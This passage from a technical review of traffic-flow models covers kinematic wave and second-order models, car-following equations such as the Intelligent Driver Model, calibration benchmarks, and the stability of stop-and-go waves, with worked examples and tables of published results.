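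In the crash example, D is at the crash site and M is 2 km upstream. There are 90 vehicles between them when the crash happens, so the free-traffic count at M after t hours is 90 + 4,500t. The queue cannot affect M for the first 6 minutes, and the congested count is 3,000(t − 0.1) + 720. The two counts are equal at t = 0.22 hours, or 13.2 minutes, which is how long a tail moving at 9.1 km/h takes to cover 2 km.

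The method is quick and adds no numerical error, but it depends on cumulative counts, where detector errors build up. A detector that consistently missed 4% of vehicles, at the low end of the average errors the National Academies report, would undercount by 180 vehicles after an hour of this demand. That is enough to misplace the tail of the example queue by about 1.1 km.

### Field tests

*Road test of a freeway model* (Hurdle and Son, 2000) compared Newell's method with detailed observations from three freeway sites in the San Francisco Bay Area. The method predicted the growth and decay of large queues very well, including the effect of vehicles joining and leaving inside the congested area. It predicted light or sporadic congestion less well, although its travel times were accurate even there.

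The main problem was estimating the capacity of each bottleneck, which the model needs as an input. How long a queue lasts is so sensitive to capacity that neither standard estimating tools nor the unusually detailed data gave a precise enough value. The 10% change in the crash example shows the same sensitivity. Hurdle and Son note that any freeway model would seem to face this problem, so a better wave equation would not solve it.

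The theory can be very accurate inside an existing queue. Mauch and Cassidy (2004), in *Freeway Traffic Oscillations*, tracked slow-and-go disturbances through queues over several days. Over distances approaching a kilometre and periods of two hours, the theory predicted vehicles' positions to within about five vehicle spacings, or about 70 metres at the example queue's spacing of 14 metres. According to *Analyses of Start-Stop Waves in Congested Freeway Traffic*, the tails of long queues stayed within about 16 spacings (about 230 metres in the example) of predictions that ignored the disturbances.

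The disturbances travelled backward at 22 to 24 km/h, and *Freeway Traffic Oscillations* reports that this speed was nearly the same for flows from about 2,000 down to 850 vehicles an hour per lane. This is good evidence that the congested branch of the triangle is straight, because on a curved branch the speed would change with the flow.

The wave speed is less constant from one place to another. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) gives 10 to 20 km/h as the usual range in earlier work. The total delay in the crash example doesn't depend on this speed, but the reach of the queue does. With the same capacity and free speed, a wave speed of 15 km/h gives a maximum reach of 6.5 km, and 24 km/h gives 9.7 km. A certifier who cares about blocked junctions therefore needs a local measurement of the wave speed, or a range wide enough to include the local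 value.

Ji and colleagues also analysed 47 hours of camera data from 6.75 km of Interstate 24 near Nashville, using an algorithm that traces the boundary of every region where traffic is slower than a chosen threshold. For thresholds of 10 to 20 mph, the boundaries moved at consistent speeds, though less consistently in the outer lanes, possibly because of the ramps. But the fronts and tails of the waves moved at different speeds, and waves merged and split several times on average. In the triangular model, by contrast, both edges of a slow band inside a queue move at the same speed, so the band can't widen, shrink or split as it travels.

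### What the model cannot produce

A small disturbance in the kinematic wave model never grows. With a triangular fundamental diagram it travels unchanged, and with a smooth concave one it spreads out and weakens. Stop-and-go waves can enter the model at its boundary and travel through it, but they cannot start in uniform traffic. A controller that makes traffic unstable could therefore pass any test run in this model.

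Drivers in the model also change speed instantly, so a car reaching the tail of the example queue drops from 100 to 14 km/h at a single point. Every controller would therefore fail a specification that limits how hard drivers brake there, even though preventing such braking is one reason to lower speed limits before a queue. Mohammadian and colleagues argue that no fluid model of traffic that forms shocks can itself limit deceleration, because the conservation rule that sets a shock's speed requires a jump.

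Limiting acceleration is easier. One extension caps it at a fixed maximum. This can reproduce some of the capacity drop, the loss of outflow once a queue has formed, but Mohammadian and colleagues warn that a realistic acceleration limit may give an unrealistic drop, and that a realistic drop may require an unrealistic limit. The original model has no capacity drop. It also has no hysteresis or scatter, because it assigns exactly one flow to each density.

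Lighthill and Whitham intended their theory for long, crowded roads, and listed several objections to using it at traffic lights. Drivers lose 5 to 10 seconds getting up to speed after a light turns green, or between a sixth and a third of a 30-second green. Arrivals also fluctuate over times as short as a signal cycle, so a smooth average can be misleading. Lighthill and Whitham suggested treating the lost seconds as extra red time, and a signal controller's model would still need this correction.

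### Second-order models and the dispute over them

Second-order models give speed an equation of its own, so that drivers need time to reach the speed on the fundamental diagram. The best-known early one, the Payne–Whitham model, dates from the 1970s:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + u\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = \frac{U(k) - u}{\tau} - \frac{\nu}{k}\frac{\partial k}{\partial x}$$

The left side is the acceleration of a driver moving with the traffic. The first term on the right pulls the driver's speed towards U(k), the speed on the fundamental diagram, over a time τ. The second makes the driver slow down when the density increases ahead, and ν sets the strength of this effect.

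This model can produce jams from small disturbances. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (Helbing and Johansson, 2008) shows that uniform traffic in Payne's version is unstable when k²|U′(k)| exceeds 1/(2τ). On the congested branch of the example triangle, k²|U′(k)| equals 1/T for each lane, where T is the 1.5-second time gap, so queued traffic is unstable when τ exceeds 0.75 seconds.

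Daganzo (1995), in *Requiem for second-order fluid approximations of traffic flow*, argued that second-order models are fundamentally flawed. He showed that any fluid model that smooths out every jump in density will, under certain conditions, make traffic drive backwards. *Derivation of Non-Local Macroscopic Traffic Equations and Consistent Traffic Pressures* (2008) illustrates this with his example of a stationary queue. The last car has a speed of zero, and the fundamental diagram also gives zero at that density, so the term that adjusts the car's speed toward the diagram's value is zero. But the density rises steeply in front of the car, so the term that depends on the density gradient is negative and the car starts to reverse.

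Daganzo's other main objection was that one of the model's two characteristic speeds exceeds the speed of the traffic. In the model, conditions behind a driver therefore affect the driver, whereas real drivers respond mostly to the road ahead.

Aw and Rascle replied in 2000 with a model that avoids both problems, and Zhang reached the same one independently. Rascle (2007), in *Some Remarks*, summarises the repair as replacing the change in traffic pressure along the road with the change that a moving driver experiences. This gives

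$$\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial t} + u\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\right)\big(u + p(k)\big) = 0$$

where the pressure p rises with density. Suppose the traffic ahead is denser but is pulling away. In the Payne–Whitham model the density term makes the driver brake, but in the Aw–Rascle model the driver speeds up because the gap is opening. The characteristic speeds are u and u − k·p′(k), neither of which is higher than the traffic's own speed.

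The repair introduces other problems. Fan, Herty and Seibold (2013), in *Comparative model accuracy of a data-fitted generalized Aw-Rascle-Zhang model*, interpret u + p(k) as the speed each driver would choose on an empty road. Drivers who prefer different speeds then stop at very different densities, although jam density should depend mainly on the road. If all the vehicles start at rest, they never move unless the model includes a term like the one with τ. The equations also fail if the diagram is exactly triangular.

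Fan and colleagues propose a generalised version in which all drivers stop at the same density. They prove that its densities and preferred speeds always stay within their initial limits, which is useful for a verifier.

Helbing and Johansson accept most of Daganzo's criticisms but not the one about fast waves. They found the same fast wave in a car-following model whose drivers respond only to the car in front. In their simulation, ten successive cars on a ring road started with different speeds, and some followers regained their normal speed before their leaders did. Each driver was correcting a different initial error, and no signal had passed forward. The fast wave also dies out within roughly the time τ. This is a convincing answer on causality, but it doesn't address cars that reverse, which Helbing and Johansson acknowledge as a weakness of Payne's model. In 2021, Mohammadian and colleagues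 still described researchers as divided into separate schools over fast waves.

### Comparing the models on data

Fan and colleagues tested the models on 1.2 km of Interstate 35W in Minneapolis, between 4 and 5 p.m. on 74 weekdays in 2003. They supplied each model with measurements from the two ends of the road and compared its predictions with a detector near the middle. As a baseline, they drew a straight line between the values at the two ends. Their error measure adds the error in density to the error in speed, each as a fraction of its usual range:

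| Method | 45 congested days | 29 uncongested days |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line interpolation | about 0.21 | 0.108 |
| Kinematic wave model | 0.228 | 0.081 |
| Aw–Rascle–Zhang | 0.208 | 0.067 |
| Generalised version | 0.184 | 0.064 |

The generalised model did best in both conditions, but on congested days the kinematic wave model was slightly worse than a straight line. Fan and colleagues explain that information travelled too slowly in the kinematic wave model. On a day when congestion built up quickly, the kinematic wave and Aw–Rascle–Zhang models predicted the onset five minutes late, and the generalised model predicted it two minutes late. In five minutes, the tail of the queue in the crash example would move about 760 metres.

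Part of the delay may come from using a smooth curve rather than a triangular one. Near the top of a smooth curve the slope is close to zero, so waves there hardly move. The interpolation also had the advantage of using more of the measurements from the two ends than the kinematic wave model did. And the test was easier than a real controller's task, because a real controller has no measurements of traffic that hasn't arrived yet.

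As with fundamental diagrams, a fair comparison has to account for extra parameters. *Theoretical vs. Empirical Classification and Prediction of Congested Traffic States* (2009) also recommends testing the models on several data sets.

In *Performance of continuum models for realworld traffic flows*, Mohammadian, Zheng and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test, comparing the best representatives of several families of models on data from the German A5 autobahn. They judged the models on delay, travel time, oscillations, capacity drop and hysteresis. In their review, they report that some models designed to keep simulated drivers from reacting to traffic behind them still had significant problems of this kind on real data. They add that the few field evaluations so far disagree about the capacity drop, and that no model is generally accepted.

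More direct comparisons may come from the IEEE Big Data Cup's *TrafficFlowBench* (2026), which accepts classical traffic models, neural networks and hybrids of the two for reconstructing and predicting traffic on the same metropolitan freeway network. For now, a certifier who adopts a second-order model gets a lower average error and a model in which traffic can become unstable, but has more parameters to bound and must still find the bottleneck's capacity.

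## Car-following models and how well they fit

Car-following models use an equation to set each driver's acceleration in response to the vehicle ahead. They can therefore limit how hard drivers brake and start a stop-and-go wave in uniform traffic, neither of which the kinematic wave model can do. These equations are the core of microsimulation, in which a computer moves every vehicle on a road individually. This detail requires more parameters, whose values differ from one driver to the next.

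### The Intelligent Driver Model

The most cited car-following model is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), according to Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. A driver at speed v, with a bumper-to-bumper gap s to the vehicle ahead, accelerates at

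$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

where s* is the gap the driver wants:

$$s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

Here Δv is the driver's speed minus that of the vehicle ahead. The values below come from an earlier fit to drivers in Shanghai, which *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (Hou, Kusari and Lin, 2024) uses as a starting point.

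| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road | 22.27 m/s (80 km/h) |
| T | Desired time gap to the vehicle ahead | 0.97 s |
| s₀ | Gap at a standstill | 3.89 m |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1.32 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 2.18 m/s² |

The v₀ term makes acceleration fade as the driver nears the desired speed. The s* term makes the driver brake when the gap is too short. The last part of s* lengthens the desired gap when the driver is closing in on the car ahead, so braking starts early.

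Suppose a driver at 10 m/s is 20 metres behind a car doing 8 m/s. The desired gap is 3.89 + 9.70 + 5.90 = 19.5 metres, and the acceleration is

$$1.32\left[1 - \left(\frac{10}{22.27}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{19.5}{20}\right)^2\right] \approx 1.32\,(1 - 0.04 - 0.95) \approx 0.01 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The driver holds a steady speed. A second later the gap is down to 18 metres, and the same formula gives braking of 0.3 m/s².

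In the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), braking grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap, so simulated drivers don't hit the car in front unless the simulation limits how hard they can brake. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider the IDM unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. A certifier can't use it to show that a lower speed limit prevents rear-end crashes, because the simulated drivers would avoid them at any speed limit.

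### Newell's and Gipps' models

Newell's simplified model, from 2002, has no acceleration equation. In congestion, each follower repeats the leader's trajectory τ seconds later and d metres further back:

$$x_n(t + \tau) = x_{n-1}(t) - d$$

In Newell's 1961 model, a driver's speed depends only on the gap to the car ahead one reaction time before. Treiber and colleagues calculate that this implies accelerations of around 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration due to gravity.

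In Gipps' model, from 1981, the driver chooses the lower of two speeds. One is the speed the driver can reach by accelerating normally. The other is the highest speed that still allows a safe stop if the leader brakes hard:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + b\left[2(s - s_0) - v\tau + \frac{v_l^2}{b_l}\right]}$$

Here τ is the reaction time, b is the hardest the driver is willing to brake, v_l is the leader's speed and b_l is the hardest the driver expects the leader to brake. Treiber and colleagues point out that without random fluctuations this model produces no traffic instabilities, a limitation it shares with the kinematic wave model.

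### From a driving rule to a fundamental diagram

In steady traffic everyone drives at the same speed and nobody accelerates. Setting Δv and the acceleration to zero in the IDM gives the gap at each speed:

$$s = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1 - (v/v_0)^4}}$$

Each vehicle takes up this gap s plus its own length ℓ, so the density is 1/(s + ℓ) and the flow is v/(s + ℓ). Computing both at every speed gives a complete fundamental diagram.

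In slow traffic the square root is close to 1, and the spacing is a standstill distance plus the distance covered in a fixed time, which is the rule behind the congested branch of the triangle. Newell's model gives the same rule, with a spacing of d + vτ, where d and τ are the driver's shifts in distance and time. In Gipps' model, where τ is the reaction time, the safe-speed equation reduces to s = s₀ + 1.5τv if drivers expect the leader to brake exactly as hard as they would themselves. A Newell driver with shifts of 1.5 seconds and 8.3 metres and a Gipps driver with a reaction time of 1 second and a standstill spacing of 8.3 metres therefore both reproduce the congested branch of the example triangle exactly.

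The IDM's flow-density curve has a rounded peak. With the same time gap, standstill spacing and free speed as the triangular diagram, and cars 5 metres long, its flow peaks at about 1,700 vehicles an hour, at around 60 km/h, compared with 2,000 for the triangle. Copying a time gap from one model into another can therefore change the capacity by 15%, even though the parameter has the same name in both.

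A steady-state diagram also can't show which driving rule is right, because models with the same diagram can respond differently when somebody brakes. That response determines whether a disturbance grows or dies out.

### Calibrating a driver

To calibrate a car-following model, researchers start with a recording of one vehicle following another. They give a simulated follower the real follower's initial position and speed, and let it respond to the recorded leader. Every tenth of a second, the model calculates an acceleration, which updates the follower's speed and position. The researchers then compare the simulated gap and speed with the recorded ones, adjust the parameters and run the simulation again until the error stops falling. Many use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best parameter sets from a population, then recombines and mutates them.

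How well a model appears to fit depends on the error measure. Hou and colleagues divide the error in the gap by the real gap, so an error of 1 metre counts as 50% at a gap of 2 metres but 5% at 20 metres. This favours accuracy in dense queues. *A car-following model with behavioural adaptation to road geometry* (Pelella, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) combines the errors in gap and speed.

Leaving out a variable can hurt a model's fit as much as choosing a parameter badly. When Pelella and colleagues made the desired speed depend on the road's curvature, the model's error on eight free-flow drives along a winding road near Naples fell by 35% on average. Curvature mattered less when drivers were following another vehicle. The error fell by 5% or more on only eight of 33 high-speed following trajectories from Japan.

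Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following laws from multi-source trajectory data*, give typical errors for the classical models. They calibrated each model in two ways, with one set of parameters for a whole data set and with separate parameters for every trajectory. The typical (root-mean-square) errors in the gap, in metres, were:

| Model | Shanghai, shared | Shanghai, separate | I-80, shared | I-80, separate | Waymo, shared | Waymo, separate |
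|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 9.0 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Gipps | 9.6 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Newell | 11.1 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

The IDM's speed errors ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 m/s with separate parameters and from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s with shared ones.

Xu and colleagues tested each separately fitted model on the same trajectory they had fitted it to, so a low error such as 1.4 metres shows how flexible the equation is, not how well it predicts. A simulation of future traffic has to represent drivers whose parameters nobody has measured. The shared-parameter errors are a better guide to how well a model would do that, although they too come from the data used for fitting.

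### Literature values and congested traffic

Engineers often take parameters from published studies instead of fitting their own. Hou and colleagues tested this practice on slow motorway traffic near Ann Arbor, Michigan, using recordings from 160 drivers whose cars carried a forward radar. They counted traffic as congested if the driver braked at least every 90 seconds and averaged no more than 40 km/h between braking events. After they removed sequences in which the radar failed or the driver was anticipating a merge, 56 following sequences remained, totalling 1.94 hours.

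Refitting reduced the errors of all five models tested, which then performed about equally well. For the IDM, the time gap rose from 0.97 to 2.05 seconds and comfortable braking fell from 2.18 to 0.50 m/s². The standstill gap rose slightly, to 4.30 metres, and the maximum acceleration fell to 1.06 m/s².

With the new values, the driver in the hand calculation, who is 20 metres behind a slower car, wants a gap of 38.5 metres and brakes at 2.9 m/s² instead of holding a steady speed. In steady traffic at 36 km/h, the gap is 25 metres instead of 14. With cars 5 metres long, this reduces the flow from about 1,900 to 1,200 vehicles an hour. A certifier who used the literature values would greatly overestimate the flow in this queue.

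The refitted values aren't reliable constants either. The desired speed came out at exactly 40 m/s (144 km/h), which looks like the edge of the search range. Drivers in a queue don't get near their desired speed, so the recordings contain almost no information about it. Hou and colleagues also measured the improvement on the same two hours of driving they used for the fit.

Video and pedal records showed driving habits that the equations miss. Drivers often coast with neither pedal pressed, so the gap opens and closes, whereas every model continually adjusts the car's speed. In very slow queues, some drivers let the idling engine pull the car along at up to about 1.4 m/s. These habits depend on having a combustion engine, so electric cars could change them.

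### Drivers who differ from themselves

A driver doesn't always follow the car in front in the same way. One driver in Hou and colleagues' data stopped 3.5 metres behind the car in front, and later in the same queue stopped just over half a metre behind it. A model with a fixed standstill gap can match only one of these stops.

In *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, Kashifi (2025) attributes some of this variation to how demanding the driving is, measured as vT/s, where v is the speed, T the desired time gap and s the actual gap. For a driver who wants 1.5 seconds and is travelling at 10 m/s, this is 0.75 at a gap of 20 metres and 1.5 at a gap of 10 metres. Under high demand, such as during a phone call, cautious drivers slow down or drop back, while risk-takers carry on as before. In a model with fixed parameters, the phone call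 changes neither group's driving.

To separate variation within a driver from variation between drivers, researchers must record each driver repeatedly in the same situation. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analyse such an experiment in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*. Eleven people followed an autonomous car through the same programme of accelerating, cruising, braking and stopping, up to 12 times each, for 109 runs in total. After subtracting the model's predictions, Zhou and colleagues attribute 75.3% of the remaining variance to differences between drivers and 24.7% to differences between runs by the same driver.

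### Scoring a distribution instead of a path

If a driver behaves differently on each run, a model should predict a range of paths and how likely each one is. A stochastic model does this by adding randomness, for example to the acceleration. Zhou and colleagues show that common ways of calibrating such models can remove the randomness or get its size wrong.

Suppose that at some moment a driver's gap averages 20 metres over many runs, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A model has the right average and an adjustable standard deviation σ. If researchers compare each simulated run with a real one and average the squared errors, the expected result is σ² + 4, which is lowest when σ = 0 and the simulated driver never varies. If they average the simulated runs before comparing, the expected result is 4 whatever σ is, so they can't estimate σ this way. If they keep only the simulated run closest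 to the real one, the best σ depends on how many runs they simulate.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using the model's exact likelihood where researchers can calculate it, and otherwise the energy score:

$$E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

where y is the observed gap and X and X′ are two independent simulated gaps. The score penalises distance from the observation but gives credit for spread. In the example, its expected value is 1.60 for σ = 0, 1.13 for σ = 2 and 1.31 for σ = 4, so the lowest score goes to the correct spread. A rule with this property, that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score, is called strictly proper.

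Calibrating with a proper score doesn't fix a poor model, however. Zhou and colleagues calibrated a noisy version of the IDM in three ways and tested it on held-out runs. When they used the energy score, the model's 90% band contained the real gap only 42.1% of the time. That figure was 34.4% when they scored only the closest simulated run, and 0.1% when they averaged the errors of the simulated runs. Even the best of the three methods greatly understated the uncertainty.

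Real drivers' deviations from the model also last longer than simulated ones. The correlation between the model's acceleration errors 5 seconds apart was 0.57 for real drivers, but 0.22 in simulations with independent noise. A driver who is too close now will probably still be too close in a few seconds. The experiment covers only one site and one prescribed speed programme, so these figures may not apply elsewhere. However, a model that fails under controlled conditions is unlikely to do better on an open motorway.

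### AutoTune and a whole motorway

Besides a car-following equation, a motorway simulation needs the traffic demand between each entrance and exit, rules for changing lanes, a mixture of drivers, and settings for the simulator itself. Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026), in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, argue that supposedly automatic calibration hides a lot of manual work on these inputs, such as choosing parameter ranges and deciding what to leave out. Researchers rarely document this work, so readers can't tell how much of a good result comes from the algorithm.

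Their benchmark, AutoTune, requires every method to specify the whole simulation in open code. Its main data are the trajectories of about 600,000 vehicles over ten days in November and December 2022, on the section of Interstate 24 that Ji and colleagues studied. It has three road networks: a 1.3 km motorway with an on-ramp, a three-mile stretch of I-24 in one direction, and the full corridor in both directions. All three run in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator.

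The benchmark compares five methods:

- SUMO's default settings, with only the traffic demand fitted.
- A genetic algorithm that fits driver, lane-changing and simulator parameters.
- SPSA, which perturbs all the parameters at random and moves them in the direction that lowers the error.
- Simulation in the loop, which fits car-following and lane-changing parameters to detector data with a global search.
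- Memory-augmented IDM, a Bayesian method that fits the IDM to individual trajectories and allows a driver's deviations to persist.

On the small network, the target was eight minutes of synthetic traffic with 400 vehicles. Lower is better in every column, and the ranges are standard deviations over random seeds:

| Method | Error in counts | Error in headway distribution | Error in speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
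| SUMO default | 5.06 ± 0.07 | 30.7 ± 5.0 | 39.8% ± 13.0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.40 ± 0.70 | 23.4 ± 6.9 | 9.6% ± 1.9 |
| Simulation in the loop | 3.71 ± 0.66 | 18.1 ± 5.7 | 5.2% ± 1.5 |
| Memory-augmented IDM | 5.93 ± 0.07 | 27.8 ± 5.1 | 32.9% ± 15.8 |
| SPSA | 3.59 ± 0.41 | 23.5 ± 5.1 | 18.1% ± 0.9 |

SPSA matched the counts best, but simulation in the loop had almost the same count error and less than a third of the speed error. Hickert and colleagues conclude that methods that fit more kinds of parameter do better. The table only partly supports this, since simulation in the loop had the lowest speed and headway errors but fits fewer kinds of parameter than SPSA or the genetic algorithm. It may also have had an advantage because the small network comes from an earlier paper that demonstrated the same method.

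In simulations of the full corridor, stop-and-go waves disappeared under every method. The genetic algorithm reproduced a day of steady congestion reasonably well, but failed on a day with waves. The underlying models may still be able to produce waves. Treiber and colleagues reproduced oscillating traffic on German motorway sections up to 13 km long with the IDM, though they judged the match qualitatively and adjusted the time gap to represent each bottleneck. The AutoTune result suggests that automatic methods don't find suitable settings by themselves.

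Most researchers ignore some of the settings that matter. Changing such parameters by 10% could more than double the error in simulated speeds. One example is the simulator's time step. When Hickert and colleagues changed only this setting, the waves visibly changed. SUMO by default sets drivers' reaction time equal to the time step, so changing the time step also changes how the simulated drivers behave. Adding 5% noise to the calibration data, which is near the low end of the errors in real loop-detector counts, also quickly degraded the results, even on the small network.

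*The Calibration Illusion* is a working paper, and its numerical results for the two larger networks are incomplete. It shows that the waves are missing mainly through speed maps, which aren't enough to rank the methods.

### Why matching the counts is not enough

Very different traffic can produce the same averages. Suppose one lane on the example triangle holds a steady density of 45 vehicles per kilometre, with everyone driving at 33 km/h and a flow of 1,500 vehicles an hour. In another lane, a detector records traffic that switches every two minutes between 100 km/h at a density of 20 and 14 km/h at a density of 70, so the flow alternates between 2,000 and 1,000 vehicles an hour. Both lanes average 1,500 vehicles an hour and 45 per kilometre over four minutes, so calibration to four-minute counts and densities can't distinguish them, even though drivers in the second lane repeatedly brake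 from 100 to 14 km/h.

Counts can also fail to show how long a queue is. In the earlier crash example, a detector at the crash site records 3,000 vehicles an hour whether 4,000 or 4,500 are arriving upstream. After half an hour, the queue is 2.9 km long at the lower arrival rate and 4.5 km long at the higher one.

Calibration can also make one error offset another. In an example from Hickert and colleagues, overly aggressive simulated drivers partly compensate for a mistake in the demand. The fit may look excellent until a ramp meter changes the demand and the errors no longer cancel. To guarantee anything about queues or waves, engineers therefore have to validate the simulated queues or waves themselves, on days they didn't use for calibration and with the controller's actions included.

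### Learned driver models

Researchers have recently let computers search for better driving equations. Xu and colleagues combined an AI agent, which studied where each candidate equation failed and proposed changes, with an evolutionary search. The result was

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda\left[\frac{v_0(s - s_0)}{s - s_0 + v_0T} - v\right] + k\,\frac{v}{s}\left(1 + \frac{s_0}{s}\right)(v_l - v)$$

The first part adjusts the driver's speed towards one that suits the gap, at a rate λ. The second part depends on the difference between the leader's speed and the driver's own, with strength k.

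With separate parameters for each trajectory, this equation had a gap error 8% to 22% lower than the best of seven classical models. With shared parameters, the advantage shrank to 0.6% in Shanghai and 7% on I-80, and Gipps' 1981 model did better on the Waymo data. Xu and colleagues refitted the coefficients to each data set and left prediction of unseen trajectories to future work.

Predicting a driver's next acceleration is much harder than fitting the gap to the car ahead. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, searched more than 10,000 candidate expressions using 4.8 million observations from two Californian freeways. Tested on drivers whose data were not used to fit it, their chosen equation explained 15.6% of the variance in average acceleration over the next second. Its typical error was 1.38 m/s², compared with about 1.50 m/s² for always guessing the average. In a similar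 test of predictions 0.8 seconds ahead, the IDM did worse than guessing the average, and three of its five parameters reached the limits of their allowed ranges.

This is a harsh test of the IDM. Abassi and colleagues excluded moments when drivers were barely accelerating, and the camera data are so noisy that unsmoothed positions give impossible accelerations of 20 m/s². Errors in acceleration partly cancel when a simulation adds up accelerations to calculate the gap, which is why the same model can track a recorded gap to within a metre or two.

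Reported accuracy is often higher for neural networks, but Abassi and colleagues warn that these figures can be inflated. Successive values in their smoothed acceleration data have a correlation of 0.93, so a network can score well by roughly repeating the last value. Neural networks also have no explicit equation from which a verifier could derive a fundamental diagram.

For now, differences between drivers affect the fit far more than the choice of equation does. In Xu and colleagues' tests, fitting the IDM separately to each trajectory cut its gap error by 73% to 88%, while replacing it with the discovered equation under shared parameters cut the error by 1% to 7%. No one can know future drivers' parameters, so a controller's world model has to cover a range of values.

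## Stop-and-go waves that arise without a bottleneck

Traffic sometimes slows to a crawl and speeds up again where there is no crash, merge or lane closure. Engineers call this a phantom jam. The kinematic wave model can't create phantom jams, and automatically calibrated simulators tend not to reproduce them.

Researchers have long disagreed about what causes these waves. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following*, report that some traffic engineers blame a bottleneck for every jam and think phantom jams only seem to lack a cause because nobody has looked far enough for it. Some physicists hold that ordinary fluctuations in speed can grow into a jam by themselves. If the engineers are right, a certifier can concentrate on bottlenecks. But if ordinary fluctuations are enough, a wave can start anywhere in dense traffic, and a badly designed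 controller could make waves more likely.

### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose a driver slows from 50 to 48 km/h. The driver behind takes a moment to respond, so the gap between them shrinks. To restore the gap, the second driver has to go slower than 48 km/h for a while, perhaps 47. The third driver then has more to correct than the second did, and far enough back somebody may have to stop.

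A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass back along it. *On the equivalence between continuum and car-following models of traffic flow* (2015) specifically requires oscillations of every frequency to shrink from each car to the next.

The standard model of this process is the optimal velocity model, which Bando and colleagues published in 1995:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \alpha\,[V(s) - v]$$

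Here V(s) is the speed a driver wants at gap s, and α is the driver's sensitivity. The inverse of α, τ = 1/α, is the time constant with which the driver adjusts speed.

The stability condition comes from disturbing steady traffic slightly. Let uₙ be the small deviation in the speed of car n, and let V′ be the slope of the speed-gap curve. The gap in front of car n changes at the rate uₙ₋₁ − uₙ, so differentiating the driving rule gives

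$$\frac{d^2u_n}{dt^2} = \alpha\left[V'\,(u_{n-1} - u_n) - \frac{du_n}{dt}\right]$$

If the car in front oscillates at an angular frequency ω, the follower oscillates at the same frequency. The ratio G of the follower's swing to the leader's satisfies

$$\frac{1}{G^2} = 1 + \frac{\omega^2\,(\omega^2 + \alpha^2 - 2\alpha V')}{(\alpha V')^2}$$

The swing shrinks when the bracket is positive. For very slow oscillations ω² is negligible, so the bracket is positive at every frequency only if

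$$V' < \frac{\alpha}{2} = \frac{1}{2\tau}$$

Helbing and Johansson derive the same condition for cars on a ring, and show that it matches the one for Payne's fluid model.

In a queue on the example triangle, where the time gap is 1.5 seconds, each extra metre of gap raises a driver's speed by 1/1.5 = 0.67 m/s, so oscillations die out only if τ is below 0.75 seconds, as in Payne's model. With τ = 1 second, the fastest-growing oscillation has a period of about 15 seconds and grows by 3.3% per car. An oscillation of 1 km/h becomes 5 km/h after 50 cars, and would reach 25 km/h after 100 if it kept growing at that rate. With τ = 0.5 seconds, an oscillation with the same period shrinks by about 6% per car and almost vanishes after 50 cars.

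Free traffic is stable in this model because drivers who have reached the speed they want don't respond to a longer gap. For realistic speed-gap curves, Helbing and Johansson find that traffic tends to be unstable at medium densities and stable at low and very high ones.

Real drivers also notice whether the gap is closing. If the model adds an acceleration of β times the speed difference, the general condition in *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models* (2024) becomes V′ < α/2 + β. The driver with τ = 1 second then needs a β of only 0.17 per second to be stable.

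The model also puts no limit on acceleration, as *A Saturation-Based Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow Dynamics* (2025) points out. With τ = 0.75 seconds, a stopped driver who sees a clear road and wants to drive at 100 km/h would accelerate at 37 m/s², almost four times the acceleration due to gravity.

The stability condition also covers only small disturbances. *Jam formation and collective motions of self-driven particles* (Sugiyama, 2014) describes a range of conditions in which smooth traffic and jammed traffic are both stable. Under those conditions, small disturbances die out, but one driver braking hard can start a lasting wave. A certifier who has proved string stability for small disturbances therefore still has to account for large ones.

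### Cars on a ring

A ring road has no bottleneck, so researchers can use it to test whether stop-and-go waves need one. Sugiyama's group in Japan reported the first demonstration that they don't in 2008. The group put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and, according to the Institute of Physics announcement, *An accident?* (2008), asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small changes in speed built up until cars were briefly stopping. Sugiyama says the jam took five minutes to form, while Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009), in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, say roughly ten. The jam moved backwards at about 20 km/h, the same speed as jams on Japanese motorways.

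The experiment shows that a stop-and-go wave can form without a bottleneck, but the conditions were demanding. Twenty-two cars on 230 metres of road is about 96 cars per kilometre, which at the requested speed of 30 km/h would give a flow of about 2,870 vehicles an hour. A motorway lane typically carries at most about 2,400. The drivers could hold that speed only by following unusually closely, and on a ring they couldn't all widen their gaps.

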